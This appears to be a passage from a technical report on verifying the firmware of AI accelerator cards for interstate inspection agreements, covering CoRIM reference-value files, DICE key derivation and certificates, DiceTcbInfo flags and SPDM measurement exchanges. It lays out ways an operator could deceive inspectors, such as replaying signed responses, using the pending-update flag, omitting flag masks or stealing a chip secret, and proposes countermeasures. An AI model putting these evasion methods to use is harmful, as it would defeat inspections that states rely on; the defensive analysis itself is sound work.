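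A validity period does not solve the problem by itself. If the March statement is valid until December, someone who delivers it in July and holds back the June statement can still mislead the Verifier. In an inspection, the operator could do this if the chipmaker's files reached the inspectorate through the operator's servers. The Verifier should get the files from a source it trusts to send the current set, such as the chipmaker, or check a revocation list or a sequence number. Inspectorates could also compare the highest sequence number each has received. The IETF working group is drafting a query format, CoSERV, for fetching such files from their providers, but a CoSERV server that only passes files on could also withhold one.

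The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft for public review, includes a more direct way to withdraw firmware. A certificate revocation list normally identifies certificates by serial number. In this design, an entry can contain a measurement instead, and the Verifier treats every certificate containing that measurement as revoked. One entry for H would cover every card running that firmware, if the card's certificates include the hash.

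Expiry also matters when inspectors reopen old cases. Suppose a card produced Evidence in March, the chipmaker's signing certificate expired in June, and a second state re-examines the Evidence in September. Thaler and colleagues leave it to each protocol or policy whether the Endorser must be in good standing when the device produces the Evidence or when the Verifier appraises it. CoRIM's procedure uses the time of appraisal, so in September the Verifier would discard the chipmaker's file and could no longer confirm a result that was correct in March. An agreement that allowed appeals would need to specify the time the Evidence was produced and require the parties to archive the files.

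### The Trusted Computing Group's wider meaning

Thaler and colleagues put Endorsements and reference values in opposite categories, but the Trusted Computing Group treats reference values as a type of Endorsement. The glossary in its DICE draft defines Endorsements as reference values, "endorsed values" (additional facts from the Endorser) or credentials that authenticate a device's identity. The draft's list of roles includes an Endorser but no Reference Value Provider. However, its rules for labelling wrapped messages give reference values and Endorsements separate labels, which is inconsistent with the glossary.

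Confusing the IETF's vocabulary with the Trusted Computing Group's could lead an inspectorate to pass a tampered card. Suppose a chipmaker follows the Trusted Computing Group's glossary and sends two inspectorates a file of "Endorsements" with the entry "firmware hash: H". The first inspectorate correctly reads the entry as a reference value, meaning that cards are allowed to run firmware with hash H. The second reads it as an Endorsement in the IETF's sense, and so could pass a tampered card because it takes the entry as confirmation that the card is running that firmware.

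The card then reports hash X. The first inspectorate's Verifier compares X with H and fails the card. The second inspectorate's Verifier has two claims about the firmware, X from the card and H from the chipmaker. If its policy only requires a trusted party to have stated that the firmware's hash is H, the card passes, and would pass even if it had reported no hash. A better policy would require a hash reported by the card itself.

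The opposite misreading causes a false failure. If an inspectorate asks a supplier for "reference values", the supplier might say it has none, because it files them under Endorsements. Every genuine card would then appear to run unknown firmware.

CoRIM reduces this risk by using separate record types for reference values and endorsed values. When a reference value matches, the Verifier copies the claim from the card's Evidence and notes that the chipmaker agrees with it, so a reference value cannot add a hash that the card did not report. A plain record of endorsed values adds its claims to every card it identifies, whatever firmware the card reports. A chipmaker that put H in the wrong type of record would reproduce the second inspectorate's error in every Verifier that read the file. An agreement should therefore specify the record type for approved hashes as well as the name.

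### CoRIM: a common file format

A CoRIM file is a collection of statements in a compact binary encoding called CBOR. Each statement is about an *environment*, which can be a whole device or one part of it. The file can identify an environment by class (such as the vendor, the model and its place in the start-up order), by group, or as a single instance with its own serial number or key. Most statements attach measurements to the environment. These can be hashes, version numbers or settings. A reference value record for the example card might contain:

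- environment: vendor "Example Chips", model "A1", first firmware layer
- firmware hash: H
- security version: 7 or higher
- debug mode: off

The Evidence matches if it contains every item in the record with an acceptable value. The Verifier ignores anything in the Evidence that the record does not mention. If the chipmaker had left out the last line, a card that reported H with debug mode on would still match, although debug mode may let an engineer interfere with running code. Besides checking that the hashes in the file were correct, an inspectorate would have to look for missing conditions or add its own rule to the appraisal policy.

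Birkholz and colleagues describe the matching procedure in detail so that different Verifiers process the same files consistently. They recommend this procedure but do not require it, and it ends before the Verifier reaches a verdict. If nothing matches, the card's claim stays in the Verifier's record without the chipmaker's support, and the policy determines what happens next. CoRIM therefore helps with syntactic and semantic interoperability, but appraisal interoperability still requires a shared policy.

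The semantic part also has gaps, because makers can include raw values in their own encoding, which a Verifier can compare without knowing what they mean. A *profile*, a document that adapts CoRIM to a particular kind of device, can explain these values. A Verifier has to reject the whole file if it does not recognise the profile. But the draft only recommends that profiles be public, so an agreement would have to require publication.

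In version 10, a single record with two hashes could mean either two acceptable versions of one component or one hash for each of two components. A card with only one of the hashes would match under the first reading but not the second, so verifiers could reach different verdicts on the same card. O'Donoghue (2026), an engineer at Qualcomm, called this "a recipe for interoperability problems" on the working group's mailing list, in *Re: CoRIM signing*. Version 12 requires a separate record for each acceptable state, except for a few types, such as ranges, that can express several states at once.

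O'Donoghue was also concerned about signatures. A manufacturer's customers may need different algorithms: some want post-quantum signatures, some cannot check them yet, and some Chinese customers require SM2, perhaps in some cases because of regulation. With one signature per file, the manufacturer would have to issue several files with the same contents. A June 2026 working copy by Birkholz and colleagues still allowed only one signature. Version 12 lets one authority sign a file with several algorithms and lets several authorities sign the same file.

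Under an agreement, an American and a Chinese inspectorate could each check the same list of hashes with an algorithm its own government accepts. The parties could also add their own signatures to the chipmaker's file once they had approved it. By default a Verifier has to check only the creator's signature, but its policy may require more, so each inspectorate could accept only lists that every party had signed.

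CoRIM can also carry a *tag list*, which identifies the sets of statements currently active. The Verifier activates everything on the list or nothing. A policy can discard statements a supplier activated unless a trusted integrator (the company that assembles the machine) has activated them too. A joint commission of the parties could take the integrator's role and issue one dated list for all inspectorates, which would prevent the disagreement between old and new lists in the worked example.

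CoRIM is not yet a standard. Version 12, dated 1 November 2026, is in working group last call, the group's final round of comments, and is intended for the standards track. The text still contains a note to check where the rules on comparing authorities apply. A reviewer of version 9 for the IETF doubted that the format was needed and suggested moving the appraisal procedure to a separate document. The working group set a March 2026 milestone for splitting the draft to make it easier to read, but version 12 still contains both parts and runs to more than 160 pages. An agreement that used CoRIM now would have to name the version.

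The Trusted Computing Group already had a format of this kind, the Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM), whose information model dates from 2019. The DICE draft accepts manifests in the XML format for software identification tags (SWID) or its compact counterpart, CoSWID, and now also lists CoRIM. A CoRIM file can contain CoSWID tags and link them to an environment, so suppliers can reuse their older CoSWID manifests. Inspectorates would probably have to read both the older manifests and CoRIM files for some time.

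### Who could supply the reference values

Birkholz and colleagues expect manufacturers, distributors or device owners to supply reference values. In an inspection, the device owner is the inspected party, so inspectors should not rely on its list of acceptable firmware.

The manufacturer is the most practical source of reference values because it knows what firmware it has released and exactly which bytes the card includes in the hash. But a signature on H shows only that the manufacturer approves the firmware, including any hidden function it has added.

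A *reproducible build* would let an inspectorate calculate H itself. A compiler turns the firmware's human-readable source code into the file that runs on the chip. Compiling the same source twice often produces slightly different files, because the compiler includes details such as the date. Developers can remove these differences, so that anyone with the same source code and tools gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. If two rival states each built the firmware on their own computers and both got H, neither would have to trust the manufacturer or the other state about which source code H represents.

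The manufacturer would have to disclose the source code, the build tools and the hashing method. The Trusted Computing Group notes that the device and the Verifier must compute the hash in the same way. If the card includes a settings file or the manufacturer's signature in the hash, an inspectorate that hashed only the compiled code would get a different result for genuine firmware. A reproducible build also doesn't show that the code is harmless, since a backdoor in the source, or one added by a compromised compiler that both states used, would be in both states' builds.

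Somebody has to read the code to find out what it does. Experts from several states could review the source together, build it, and sign a CoRIM file containing its hash, H. No state would then have to take another's word for what the code with hash H does. Manufacturers would resist this option more than any other, because firmware source code contains trade secrets. A reviewer who found a flaw could also keep quiet and let an intelligence service exploit it, and reviewers can miss a well-hidden backdoor.

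Updates would regularly cause problems. When the manufacturer fixed an urgent flaw, operators would have to choose between running the approved version with the flaw and the corrected version without approval. A state could also delay its signature to put pressure on another. The parties could reduce these problems by reviewing only the changes since the last approved version and setting a deadline after which the new hash would be provisionally acceptable. However, a manufacturer could exploit the deadline to get something past the reviewers in a supposedly urgent update.

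An inspectorate that had read and compiled every line of the firmware would still depend on the chipmaker's Endorsement of the card's signing key.

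## DICE: how a chip derives its identity from its code

If the accelerator card kept one permanent signing key where its firmware could read it, tampered firmware could sign the hash of the approved version and pass every check. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) prevents this by having the card compute its keys from a secret in the chip and the hashes of its firmware each time it starts, so changing the firmware changes the keys.

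The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) is for designers of chips without access to a TPM. DICE adds very little to such a chip. Electronic Design's *TCG Rolls the DICE for Automotive Security* calls it a root of trust with "near zero cost", and Mihalcea notes in conference slides that it needs no permanent storage beyond the chip's secret. *DICE*, a review by Linaro, which develops software for Arm processors, traces the design to Microsoft. It lists products from Microchip, Micron, Winbond and NVIDIA, though the NVIDIA example is a network card.

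### The chain of secrets

Each chip has a *Unique Device Secret* (UDS), a long random number that only the boot hardware can read. When the card starts, the boot hardware goes through four steps:

1. It hashes the first layer of firmware, layer 0. It may also measure hardware settings that affect how layer 0 runs.
2. It combines the UDS with this measurement to make a *Compound Device Identifier* (CDI).
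3. It blocks access to the UDS until the next reset and erases any traces of it from memory.
4. It starts layer 0 and gives it the CDI.

Despite its name, the CDI is a secret, and outsiders never see it. Layer 0 then does for layer 1 what the boot hardware did for layer 0. It hashes layer 1, combines its own CDI with the hash, erases its own CDI and passes on the new one. If *m*(*n*) is the measurement of layer *n* and F is the combining function, then

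CDI(0) = F(UDS, *m*(0))

CDI(*n* + 1) = F(CDI(*n*), *m*(*n* + 1)).

Written out in full, CDI(2) = F(F(F(UDS, *m*(0)), *m*(1)), *m*(2)). Each layer's secret therefore depends on the chip and all the code from layer 0 through that layer, but not on later layers.

The Trusted Computing Group suggests two choices for F. The boot hardware can join the UDS and the measurement end to end and hash the result, or it can use HMAC, a standard function that mixes a secret key with a message. HMAC provides as many bits of security as there are bits in the hash's output, while the plain hash provides only about half as many.

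Whichever function F the maker chooses, it must prevent anyone from working out the UDS from the CDI, even if they know the measurement. Layer 0 holds the CDI and can easily compute its own hash, so a reversible F would let it recover the UDS. F must also preserve the strength of the UDS, whose length limits the strength of every key made from it. Knowing the CDI for one version of the firmware must not help anyone compute the CDI for another. The specification does not list this as a separate requirement, but cryptographers expect it of HMAC.

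A one-way F would be useless without the lock in step 3. F is public, and so is the hash of the approved layer 0, which appears on the inspectorate's list. If a tampered layer 0 could read the UDS, it could compute F(UDS, approved hash) and obtain the approved version's secret. For the same reason, layer 1 must never be able to read CDI(0). The lock can be memory that can be read only once, an instruction that closes access, or a circuit that checks whether the processor is running the boot hardware's own instructions.

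A debugger can read a chip's memory, so while the debug port is on, any attempt to read the UDS must fail or return an unrelated value, such as zeros. A card that starts with the port on therefore cannot compute its usual keys. But the rules let later software switch the port on after the boot hardware has used the real UDS. The card would then keep its genuine keys while an engineer examined or altered running code, and the inspectorate would learn that the port was on only if the Evidence included it.

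### From secrets to keys and certificates

Each layer generates a key pair from its CDI. The pair generated from CDI(0) is the *DeviceID*. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the DeviceID's public key in the factory.

Layer 0 uses the DeviceID private key to act as an *embedded certificate authority*, a certificate issuer inside the chip. It computes layer 1's key pair, puts the public key and the hash of layer 1 in a certificate, and signs it. Layer 1 does the same for layer 2. The last layer's key, the *alias key*, signs the answer to the inspectorate's nonce. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference apply this scheme to firmware, a bootloader and the Linux kernel, where each layer clears its private keys after certifying the next.

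The same certificate thus contains both the hash and the key, and the inspectorate can follow the signatures from the alias key up to the manufacturer. It still needs the nonce, because an operator could save the certificates from a day when the card ran approved firmware and present them years later. They might not have expired, since chips without a secure clock conventionally give their certificates an expiry date at the end of the year 9999, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2026), a draft for public review. The certificates alone prove only that the card once ran that firmware. Provided that nobody has copied the alias private key, a signature on a fresh nonce proves more, because the card can compute that key only by starting the same code again.

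A Verifier never computes a CDI, so the Trusted Computing Group can let the manufacturer choose F without harming interoperability. For the same reason, a Verifier can't check that the chip derived its keys at all, so the inspectorate again depends on the manufacturer's Endorsement or on an inspection of the chip's design.

Some chips depart from the simple scheme for a legitimate reason. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, requires keys to come from an approved random number generator. A chip that cannot make its generator produce the same output at every start may generate each key once and store it. In that case, the Trusted Computing Group requires a safeguard that depends on the CDI, for example encrypting the stored key, so that changed code either gets a different key or cannot recover the old one.

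### A card with three layers

Suppose layer 0 is a small program that sets up the card's identity, layer 1 is a loader and layer 2 is the main firmware. The table uses invented four-character values, but real hashes are at least 64 characters long. Bold marks what differs from the original card.

| | Original card | One byte changed in layer 1 | One byte changed in layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of layer 0 | A3F0 | A3F0 | **7E29** |
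| Hash of layer 1 | 5D12 | **91BB** | 5D12 |
| Hash of layer 2 | E806 | E806 | E806 |
| CDI(0) | 19B7 | 19B7 | **D402** |
| CDI(1) | 62CE | **0E84** | **3B9F** |
| CDI(2) | F05A | **B36D** | **66A1** |
| DeviceID public key | 8A33 | 8A33 | **15E8** |
| Layer 1 public key | 40D9 | **2F60** | **D97C** |
| Alias public key | C71E | **95A2** | **0B45** |
| Manufacturer's certificate | For key 8A33 | For key 8A33 | **None for key 15E8** |
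| Layer 1 certificate | Hash 5D12, signed by 8A33 | **Hash 91BB, signed by 8A33** | **Hash 5D12, signed by 15E8** |
| Alias certificate | Hash E806, signed by 40D9 | **Hash E806, signed by 2F60** | **Hash E806, signed by D97C** |

When layer 1 changes, the DeviceID and the manufacturer's certificate stay the same, so the inspectorate can still follow the chain to its trust anchor and confirm that the card is genuine. It then fails the card for unknown firmware because the hash 91BB is not on its list. The hash of layer 2 is still on the list, but the inspectorate should disregard it because the unknown layer 1 made that measurement.

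The alias key changes too, even though layer 2 is the same. An inspectorate should therefore record the DeviceID at installation, because if it recorded the alias key instead, it would fail to recognise the card after any update to layer 1.

A change to layer 0 is more disruptive because it gives the card a new DeviceID that the manufacturer has not certified. The card can no longer compute the private key that matches the old certificate, so the inspectorate sees an unknown signer and has to reject the Evidence without reading it. This is correct if someone has tampered with layer 0, but a legitimate security fix has the same effect until the manufacturer certifies the new key.

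Such a fix would also give the operator a chance to swap the card. The card never holds the old and new private keys at the same time, so it cannot sign a statement with both to prove that it is the same card. If layer 0 issues certificates, the draft profiles require the manufacturer's certificate for that layer to include a name unique to the device. If the manufacturer used the same name in the new certificate, the inspectorate could match the two certificates, but it would have to trust the manufacturer to have checked that the new key came from the same card. Otherwise an inspector would have to be present during the update.

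Makers can avoid most of this by keeping layer 0 permanent. The Trusted Computing Group lets them store it in read-only memory or one-time fuses, and in 2024 it changed the name of layer 0 from "first mutable code" to "first measured code" because the code need not be changeable. On many Arm processors, the first changeable program is large enough to need an occasional update. Linaro therefore proposes adding a tiny layer that handles only identity and never changes.

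An operator who stole a secret could avoid all these consequences. If a flaw in layer 0 let an attacker read CDI(0), which is 19B7 in the example, the attacker could compute F(19B7, 5D12) and then every later secret of the approved firmware. Another computer could then answer the inspectorate's nonces while the card ran something else. The Trusted Computing Group recommends correcting layer 0, which gives the card a new CDI. An operator who had stolen the secret on purpose would be unlikely to install the correction, so the inspectorate would also have to stop accepting the old DeviceID.

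The alias key is more exposed because the last layer has to keep using it. Linaro warns that if this layer is an operating system kernel, any code in the kernel can use the key. An attacker who broke in after the card started could sign approved values while running modified code. Linaro suggests having a separate protected environment hold the key and answer nonces. The Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification secures sensitive information while enhancing device performance* (2025) announced a standard for such a component, the DICE Protection Environment, which keeps these operations separate from the ordinary firmware.

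### The DiceTcbInfo extension

DICE certificates use X.509, the format also used for website certificates. X.509 lets an issuer add blocks of data called extensions. The main DICE extension is DiceTcbInfo, where TCB stands for trusted computing base, the parts of a device on which its security depends. The fields below come from version 1.3 RC1 of the DICE Attestation Architecture, a draft of July 2026.

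| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| vendor, model | Who made the measurement, and the product name |
| layer, index, type | Which layer it is about, which of several similar parts, and what kind of measurement it is |
| version, svn | Version text and security version number |
| fwids | Hashes of firmware or settings, each with its algorithm |
| integrityRegisters | Hashes with names or numbers, for example for a series of events during start-up |
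| flags, flagsMask | Operating conditions, and which of them the device reports |
| vendorInfo | Data in the maker's own encoding |

Version 1.1, which the Trusted Computing Group published in January 2024, has the same fields except integrityRegisters. A Verifier written for version 1.1 might be unable to read an extension that includes that field.

The draft's most important rule is that if changing a value would change the CDI, the Evidence in this extension must include that value. For instance, a card that mixes a settings file into its keys cannot report only the hash of its code. The Evidence may omit values that nobody can physically change.

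There are nine operational flags. *debug* means someone can debug the layer, *recovery* means it is recovering from a failure, and *notConfigured* means it is not set up for normal operation. *notSecure* is a general warning. The other five are *notReplayProtected*, *notIntegrityProtected* (unauthorised updates could modify the layer), *notRuntimeMeasured* (nothing measures the layer after it loads), *notImmutable* and *notTcb*. A tenth bit only fixes the length of the field.

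A flag of 0 could mean that the condition is absent or that the card never checked for it. The mask separates the two cases, as the debug flag shows:

| debug in flags | debug in flagsMask | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, or no mask at all | Debugging is on |
| 0 | 1, or no mask at all | Debugging is off |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | Unknown; the Verifier ignores the flag |

If the card sends flags without a mask, the Verifier must treat every flag as meaningful. Published version 1.1 has the same rule. This default is risky because 0 is the favourable value for all nine flags. If a programmer fills the field with zeros and omits the mask, the card reports that it is configured, secure, immutable, closed to debugging and measured while running, even if it checked none of those things. A card that omits the flags field as well reports nothing about them. An agreement should require a mask, and inspectorates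 should test on sample cards whether each flag changes when the condition it describes changes.

### Where two makers can differ

All twelve fields of DiceTcbInfo are optional. The data format allows an extension with none of them, although the rule about CDI inputs would normally forbid it. One maker could report a hash in fwids, another in integrityRegisters and a third in vendorInfo, where an inspectorate could read it only with the maker's documentation. Even a hash in the usual field needs an explanation, because the draft leaves the description of how the card computes it to the maker's Endorsements.

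The extension is optional too. A maker may put Evidence in the certificate as a single DiceTcbInfo, a sequence of them, a compressed sequence, a set of IETF claims, a software manifest or a wrapped message (in CBOR or the text format JSON). It may also use a separate signed certificate or a signed manifest. An inspectorate's software would have to handle all eight forms to be sure of reading any compliant card.

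Debug mode has a similar problem. The draft permits five ways to report an unusual mode:

- the card runs different firmware in that mode, so the hash changes
- it sets a flag
- it uses vendorInfo
- it uses another Evidence format
- the previous layer withholds the CDI, so the layer cannot make its keys

An inspectorate that checked only the flag could miss a card that correctly reported debugging in vendorInfo.

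Every X.509 extension has an object identifier, which software uses to determine how to read the data that follows. The identifier for DiceTcbInfo is ambiguous because some vendors had already used it for their own formats before the Trusted Computing Group defined the extension. The group therefore created a second identifier, DiceTcbInfoAlias, for an extension with the same content. Those vendors should use the alias for their compliant products, and other makers should generally avoid it. Verifiers still have to recognise the old products, perhaps by looking for the vendor's name in the certificate, and the vendors are responsible for telling them how. An inspectorate that had not been told could misread an old card's data or reject it as damaged.

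Existing certificate software that doesn't support DICE can still verify a DICE chain, so it could accept a card with tampered firmware because the signatures are valid. Issuers can guard against this by marking the DICE extension as critical, because X.509 requires software to reject a certificate with a critical extension it doesn't recognize. The draft only recommends this marking, but an agreement could require it.

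DICE therefore provides good syntactic interoperability for the certificate chain but much less for its contents. Linaro found no standard implementation, only separate ones that companies wrote from their own readings of the specification. It considered it a valid concern that DICE might increase the fragmentation it was meant to reduce. An agreement could narrow the choices with a profile of a few pages that specified one encoding, a list of mandatory fields and one place to report debugging.

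### Google's profile

Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, for example, specifies the inputs, cryptography and certificates that the hardware requirements leave open. Google states that the profile is not meant to be a formal standard, so it would be awkward to cite in a treaty. It may still become common, because Linaro reports that Google was moving to require it in Android.

The profile has five inputs of fixed length: the hash of the code, configuration data, a hash representing whoever may authorise code for the device, a one-byte mode, and an optional hidden input. From these, each layer can make two secrets instead of one. With KDF for a key derivation function, H for a hash and + for joining data end to end, the formulas for the first layer are, slightly simplified:

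CDI_Attest = KDF(UDS, H(code + configuration + authority + mode + hidden))

CDI_Seal = KDF(UDS, H(authority + mode + hidden))

The attestation secret changes with every update, as in the Trusted Computing Group's design. The sealing secret doesn't depend on the code or configuration, so it stays the same across updates. A phone can use the sealing secret to encrypt data it still needs to read after an update. Later layers derive each secret from the previous layer's secret of the same kind instead of from the UDS.

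The difference at the top of the certificate chain is more useful to an inspectorate. At each boot, before locking the UDS, the boot hardware derives the same key pair directly from it. The manufacturer certifies the public key in the factory. The boot hardware signs layer 0's certificate with the private key, then destroys that key before layer 0 starts. If layer 0 changes, the same key signs its new certificate. In the worked example, the inspectorate would recognise the card and see an unknown hash for layer 0 instead of rejecting an unknown signer. It could record one public key at installation and use it for the life of the card.

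Some of Google's choices fit poorly with the Trusted Computing Group's draft. The mode can be only one of "not configured", "normal", "debug" or "recovery", while DiceTcbInfo can flag debugging and recovery together. The hidden input affects the attestation secret but never appears in a certificate. Google intends it for values such as an extra secret that changes when a device changes owner. The draft says that every value contributing to the CDI must appear in the Evidence, which, read literally, would forbid leaving the hidden input out. Two cards of the same make could also differ in a way that doesn't appear in either card's certificates, so an agreement should require makers to set the hidden input to zero or document it.

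### What a proof of the code covers

DICE code is short, which makes it a good candidate for formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. *A Formally Verified Implementation of DICE Measured Boot* (Tao, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) presents a verified program for the boot stage and layer 0. The proof shows that the program computes the right outputs, never reads or writes memory it should not, and does not leak secrets through its running time or its use of the processor's cache. The proof also covers the code that writes the X.509 certificates. On a commercial microcontroller, the program was about as small and fast as an unverified version.

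The proof assumes that the chip's hardware locks the UDS, that the cryptographic algorithms are strong, and that the proof checker and compiler work correctly. It does not cover physical attacks by a state that has the card in its own laboratory. Still, it would remove one worry for inspectorates, that a flaw in layer 0 could expose CDI(0). Two rival states could each rerun the proof on their own computers, but they would still have to establish that the chips contain this program and no other.

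### What DICE leaves to the factory

The Trusted Computing Group requires every UDS to be statistically unique and unrelated to any other, but lets the manufacturer decide how to create it. According to the group's glossary, the manufacturer or owner may know the value, depending on the process.

Anyone with a copy of a card's UDS can combine it with the public hash of layer 0, compute every key and forge that card's Evidence on any computer. An inspectorate could not prevent this by recording the card's public key at installation, because the forger would have the matching private key. The card's Evidence would look the same whether or not a copy of the UDS existed.

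Google describes three ways to create the UDS and certify the key made from it:

- *Pre-generation.* A controlled facility generates the UDS and its certificate, and the factory writes them to the chip. The facility must not keep the secret, but the secret has existed outside the chip.
- *Factory certification.* The chip combines randomness of its own with randomness from the factory, and outputs only the public key. A certificate issuer in the factory signs it.
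- *Certification on demand.* The chip makes its UDS in the same way, but the manufacturer keeps only a hash of the public key. An online issuer signs a certificate later, when someone asks for one.

An inspectorate should prefer the methods in which the chip contributes randomness, because then no complete copy of the secret has to exist outside the chip. The inspectorate would still need evidence that the chip's random source was sound. In the third method, the manufacturer may give the issuer a list of all the hashes. Google counts it as a disadvantage that the list reveals how many devices exist. Parties to an agreement that limited the number of AI chips might want that information, but a manufacturer could leave chips off the list.

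The inspectorate could also add its own certificate. The draft profiles include local certificates, which an owner's certificate authority issues after manufacture. Under an agreement, a joint authority could issue these certificates instead, one for each card that inspectors saw installed. Other states could then check a signed record in a standard format to confirm which card the inspectors had seen, but not whether someone had copied its UDS.

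Finally, the Trusted Computing Group permits designs in which the manufacturer can update the boot hardware's own program through a secure process. The boot hardware does not measure itself, and the rules recommend that such an update leave the CDI unchanged. The manufacturer could therefore replace the root of trust on an installed card without changing any hash, key or certificate that the inspectorate sees. An agreement could require boot hardware whose program nobody can alter after manufacture.

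The Trusted Computing Group accepts that some trust has to come from outside the automated checks, and gives design reviews, audits of manufacturing and physical security as examples. Under an agreement between rival states, inspectors might have to watch the factory put the secrets into the chips, possibly years before the chips are installed in a data centre.

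## SPDM: how a component reports its measurements

DICE gives the accelerator card certificates and a key for answering nonces. DMTF's Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) defines the messages another machine uses to ask for the certificates and answers, which DICE doesn't define. The machine that asks is the *Requester*, and the component that answers is the *Responder*. In a server, the card could be the Responder, and the management controller or the main processor could be the Requester.

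This arrangement suits a server's owner who wants to know whether a new part is genuine. It suits a foreign inspectorate less well, because the operator controls the Requester. The inspectorate can choose the nonce, but the operator's machine passes it to the card and sends back the answers. What the inspectorate can conclude therefore depends on how much of the exchange the card signs.

### One exchange from start to finish

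A full exchange has seven pairs of messages. The Requester sends the first message in each pair.

| Messages | What the card sends | What the Requester learns |
|---|---|---|
| GET_VERSION, VERSION | The SPDM versions it supports | Which version to use |
| GET_CAPABILITIES, CAPABILITIES | Flags for optional features, time limits and buffer sizes | Whether the card can supply certificates, answer a challenge and sign measurements |
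| NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS, ALGORITHMS | Its choice from the Requester's list | Which hash and signature algorithms the card will use |
| GET_DIGESTS, DIGESTS | A hash of each certificate chain | Whether the certificates differ from those on file |
| GET_CERTIFICATE, CERTIFICATE | A certificate chain | Which device the card claims to be, and who vouches for it |
| CHALLENGE, CHALLENGE_AUTH | A signature | That the card holds the matching private key |
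| GET_MEASUREMENTS, MEASUREMENTS | Measurements, with a signature if requested | Which firmware and settings the card reports |

The first request always uses the version 1.0 format so that old and new devices can start communicating. DMTF does not specify how the card should choose among the algorithms a Requester offers, so the Requester has to leave any untrusted algorithm off its list.

Anyone can copy a certificate chain, so the exchange up to and including the certificates doesn't prove much. The proof comes from the challenge, in which the Requester sends a 32-byte nonce and the card signs a record of the conversation that includes the nonce. If someone had altered an earlier message, for example to make the two sides settle on a weaker algorithm, the signature check would fail.

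A measurement request erases the record that the challenge signature would have covered. DMTF therefore recommends completing at least one challenge first. If new firmware takes effect during the exchange, the card must refuse or ignore further requests until the Requester starts again from GET_VERSION. (Requests inside an encrypted session follow a separate policy, which the Requester selects.)

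### Inside a measurement block

The card reports each measurement in a *measurement block*. The block below contains the SHA-384 hash of the card's main firmware.

| Length in bytes | Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Index | 2 | Number of this measurement on this card |
| 1 | Measurement specification | 1 | The rest follows DMTF's format |
| 2 | Measurement size | 51 | Length of the remaining fields |
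| 1 | Value type | 1 | A hash of changeable firmware |
| 2 | Value size | 48 | Length of the hash |
| 48 | Value | H | The hash itself |

The whole block is 55 bytes long. One bit of the value type shows whether the value is a hash or raw data. The other seven bits show what the card measured, such as read-only code, changeable firmware, hardware settings, firmware settings or a security version number. Raw data lets an inspectorate read a setting directly. The Requester can ask for raw data, but the card may return a hash if the data is confidential.

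The index alone may not show what was measured. DMTF reserves numbers 240 to 254 but lets makers use 1 to 239 as they like, so index 5 could refer to a bootloader on one card and a fan setting on another. A card can include a *measurement manifest* that explains its numbering, but DMTF leaves the manifest's format to others.

The value type can mislead too. According to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements*, the first block on that network adapter has the type for raw firmware settings, but its four bytes are a version number. SPDM 1.4 has a separate type for firmware versions. Software written only from DMTF's document would parse the block correctly but misclassify the number as a setting. SPDM therefore works well as a common format for measurements, but much of their meaning has to come from the maker's documentation.

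On every card that supports it, index 254 is for the *device mode*, which includes the state of the debug port. DMTF warns against trusting a device in *invasive* debug mode, because an engineer could then read or change its keys. The measurement block at this index can report whether this mode is on now, whether it has been on since the last reset, and whether it has ever been on since the device left manufacturing. Under DICE, an operator might open the port after start-up and close it before the inspection. The history in this block would expose that, if the card records it accurately.

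Each debug state has a companion bit that works like the mask in DiceTcbInfo, except that the bit is a required part of the block. A manufacturer can still leave out the whole block.

Some cards combine a series of events, such as the steps of a start-up, into one *hash-extended* measurement. The value begins as zeros, *E*(0), and the card updates it with each new item of data *d*:

*E*(*n*) = hash(*E*(*n* − 1) + *d*(*n*)),

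where + means joining end to end. Removing or reordering an event changes the final value. Nobody can work out the events from that value, so the Verifier also needs the card's event log, which SPDM can transfer. It repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the signed value.

### What the signature covers

The card signs more than the measurement blocks. Let VCA be the six messages that settle the version, capabilities and algorithms. The signed record is

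*L* = VCA + request 1 + response 1 + … + request *n* + response *n*,

without the signature at the end of the last response. The card signs *L* together with the label "measurements signing". Challenges have a different label, so nobody can pass off one kind of signature as the other.

The last request contains the Requester's nonce, which prevents replay. Every response contains a nonce from the card, so that a Requester cannot choose exactly what the card signs.

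Suppose that on Monday the card ran approved firmware with hash H and answered nonce 3C91. On Tuesday it is running firmware with hash X, and the inspectorate sends nonce 7A05. The operator has several ways to cheat:

| What the operator does | What the inspectorate finds |
|---|---|
| Returns Monday's response | The signature fails, because it covers 3C91 and the inspectorate's record contains 7A05 |
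| Changes X to H in Tuesday's response | The signature fails, because the card signed X |
| Returns Monday's request and response together | The signature is valid, but the request contains 3C91 |
| Asks the card for measurements of firmware it has not yet started | The signature and nonce are both valid, but a flag in the request is set |

In the third case, the inspectorate must look for its nonce in the request, because the card's response does not repeat it. A Verifier that checked only the signature would accept Monday's answer. Sokolov found the same kind of omission in Veraison's TPM modules.

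In the fourth case, the operator exploits a legitimate feature. When an update is waiting to take effect, a Requester can set a flag to ask for the new measurements instead of the current ones. An operator could load the approved firmware as a pending update, request its hash with the inspectorate's nonce, and keep running the unapproved version. The flag is part of the signed record, so the operator cannot hide it, but the Verifier has to check it.

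Signing takes time, so a Requester may send several measurement requests and ask for a signature only on the last. That signature covers the whole series if no other kind of message interrupts it. For example, if the Requester asks for a certificate after the third measurement, the record to be signed restarts and the signature does not cover the first three measurements. The inspectorate should therefore use only the measurement blocks that the signature covers.

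For the same reason, it could not prove anything to a second state by forwarding only the last response. The second state would also need the six negotiation messages, every measurement request and response in the series, and the certificate chain. SPDM Evidence is a transcript of all these messages, which is harder to file and exchange than a single signed document.

A valid signature also doesn't show when the card took the measurement. The capability flag MEAS_FRESH_CAP indicates whether the card takes new measurements on request. If the flag is 1, the card can measure itself again without a reset and must do so for every request. If it is 0, the card may return values from the last time it started, perhaps 40 days ago. A Requester that wants new measurements must then get the card reset, which would interrupt any computation running on it. Parties to an agreement would have to choose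 between requiring cards with the flag set to 1 and scheduling resets.

### Certificate slots

A card can store up to eight certificate chains in *slots* numbered 0 to 7. Slot 0 is the default and normally contains the manufacturer's chain. The company that assembles the server, or the server's owner, can fill the others. Unless the card supports multiple keys, it has one key pair for each signature algorithm, so different authorities can certify the same key through chains in different slots.

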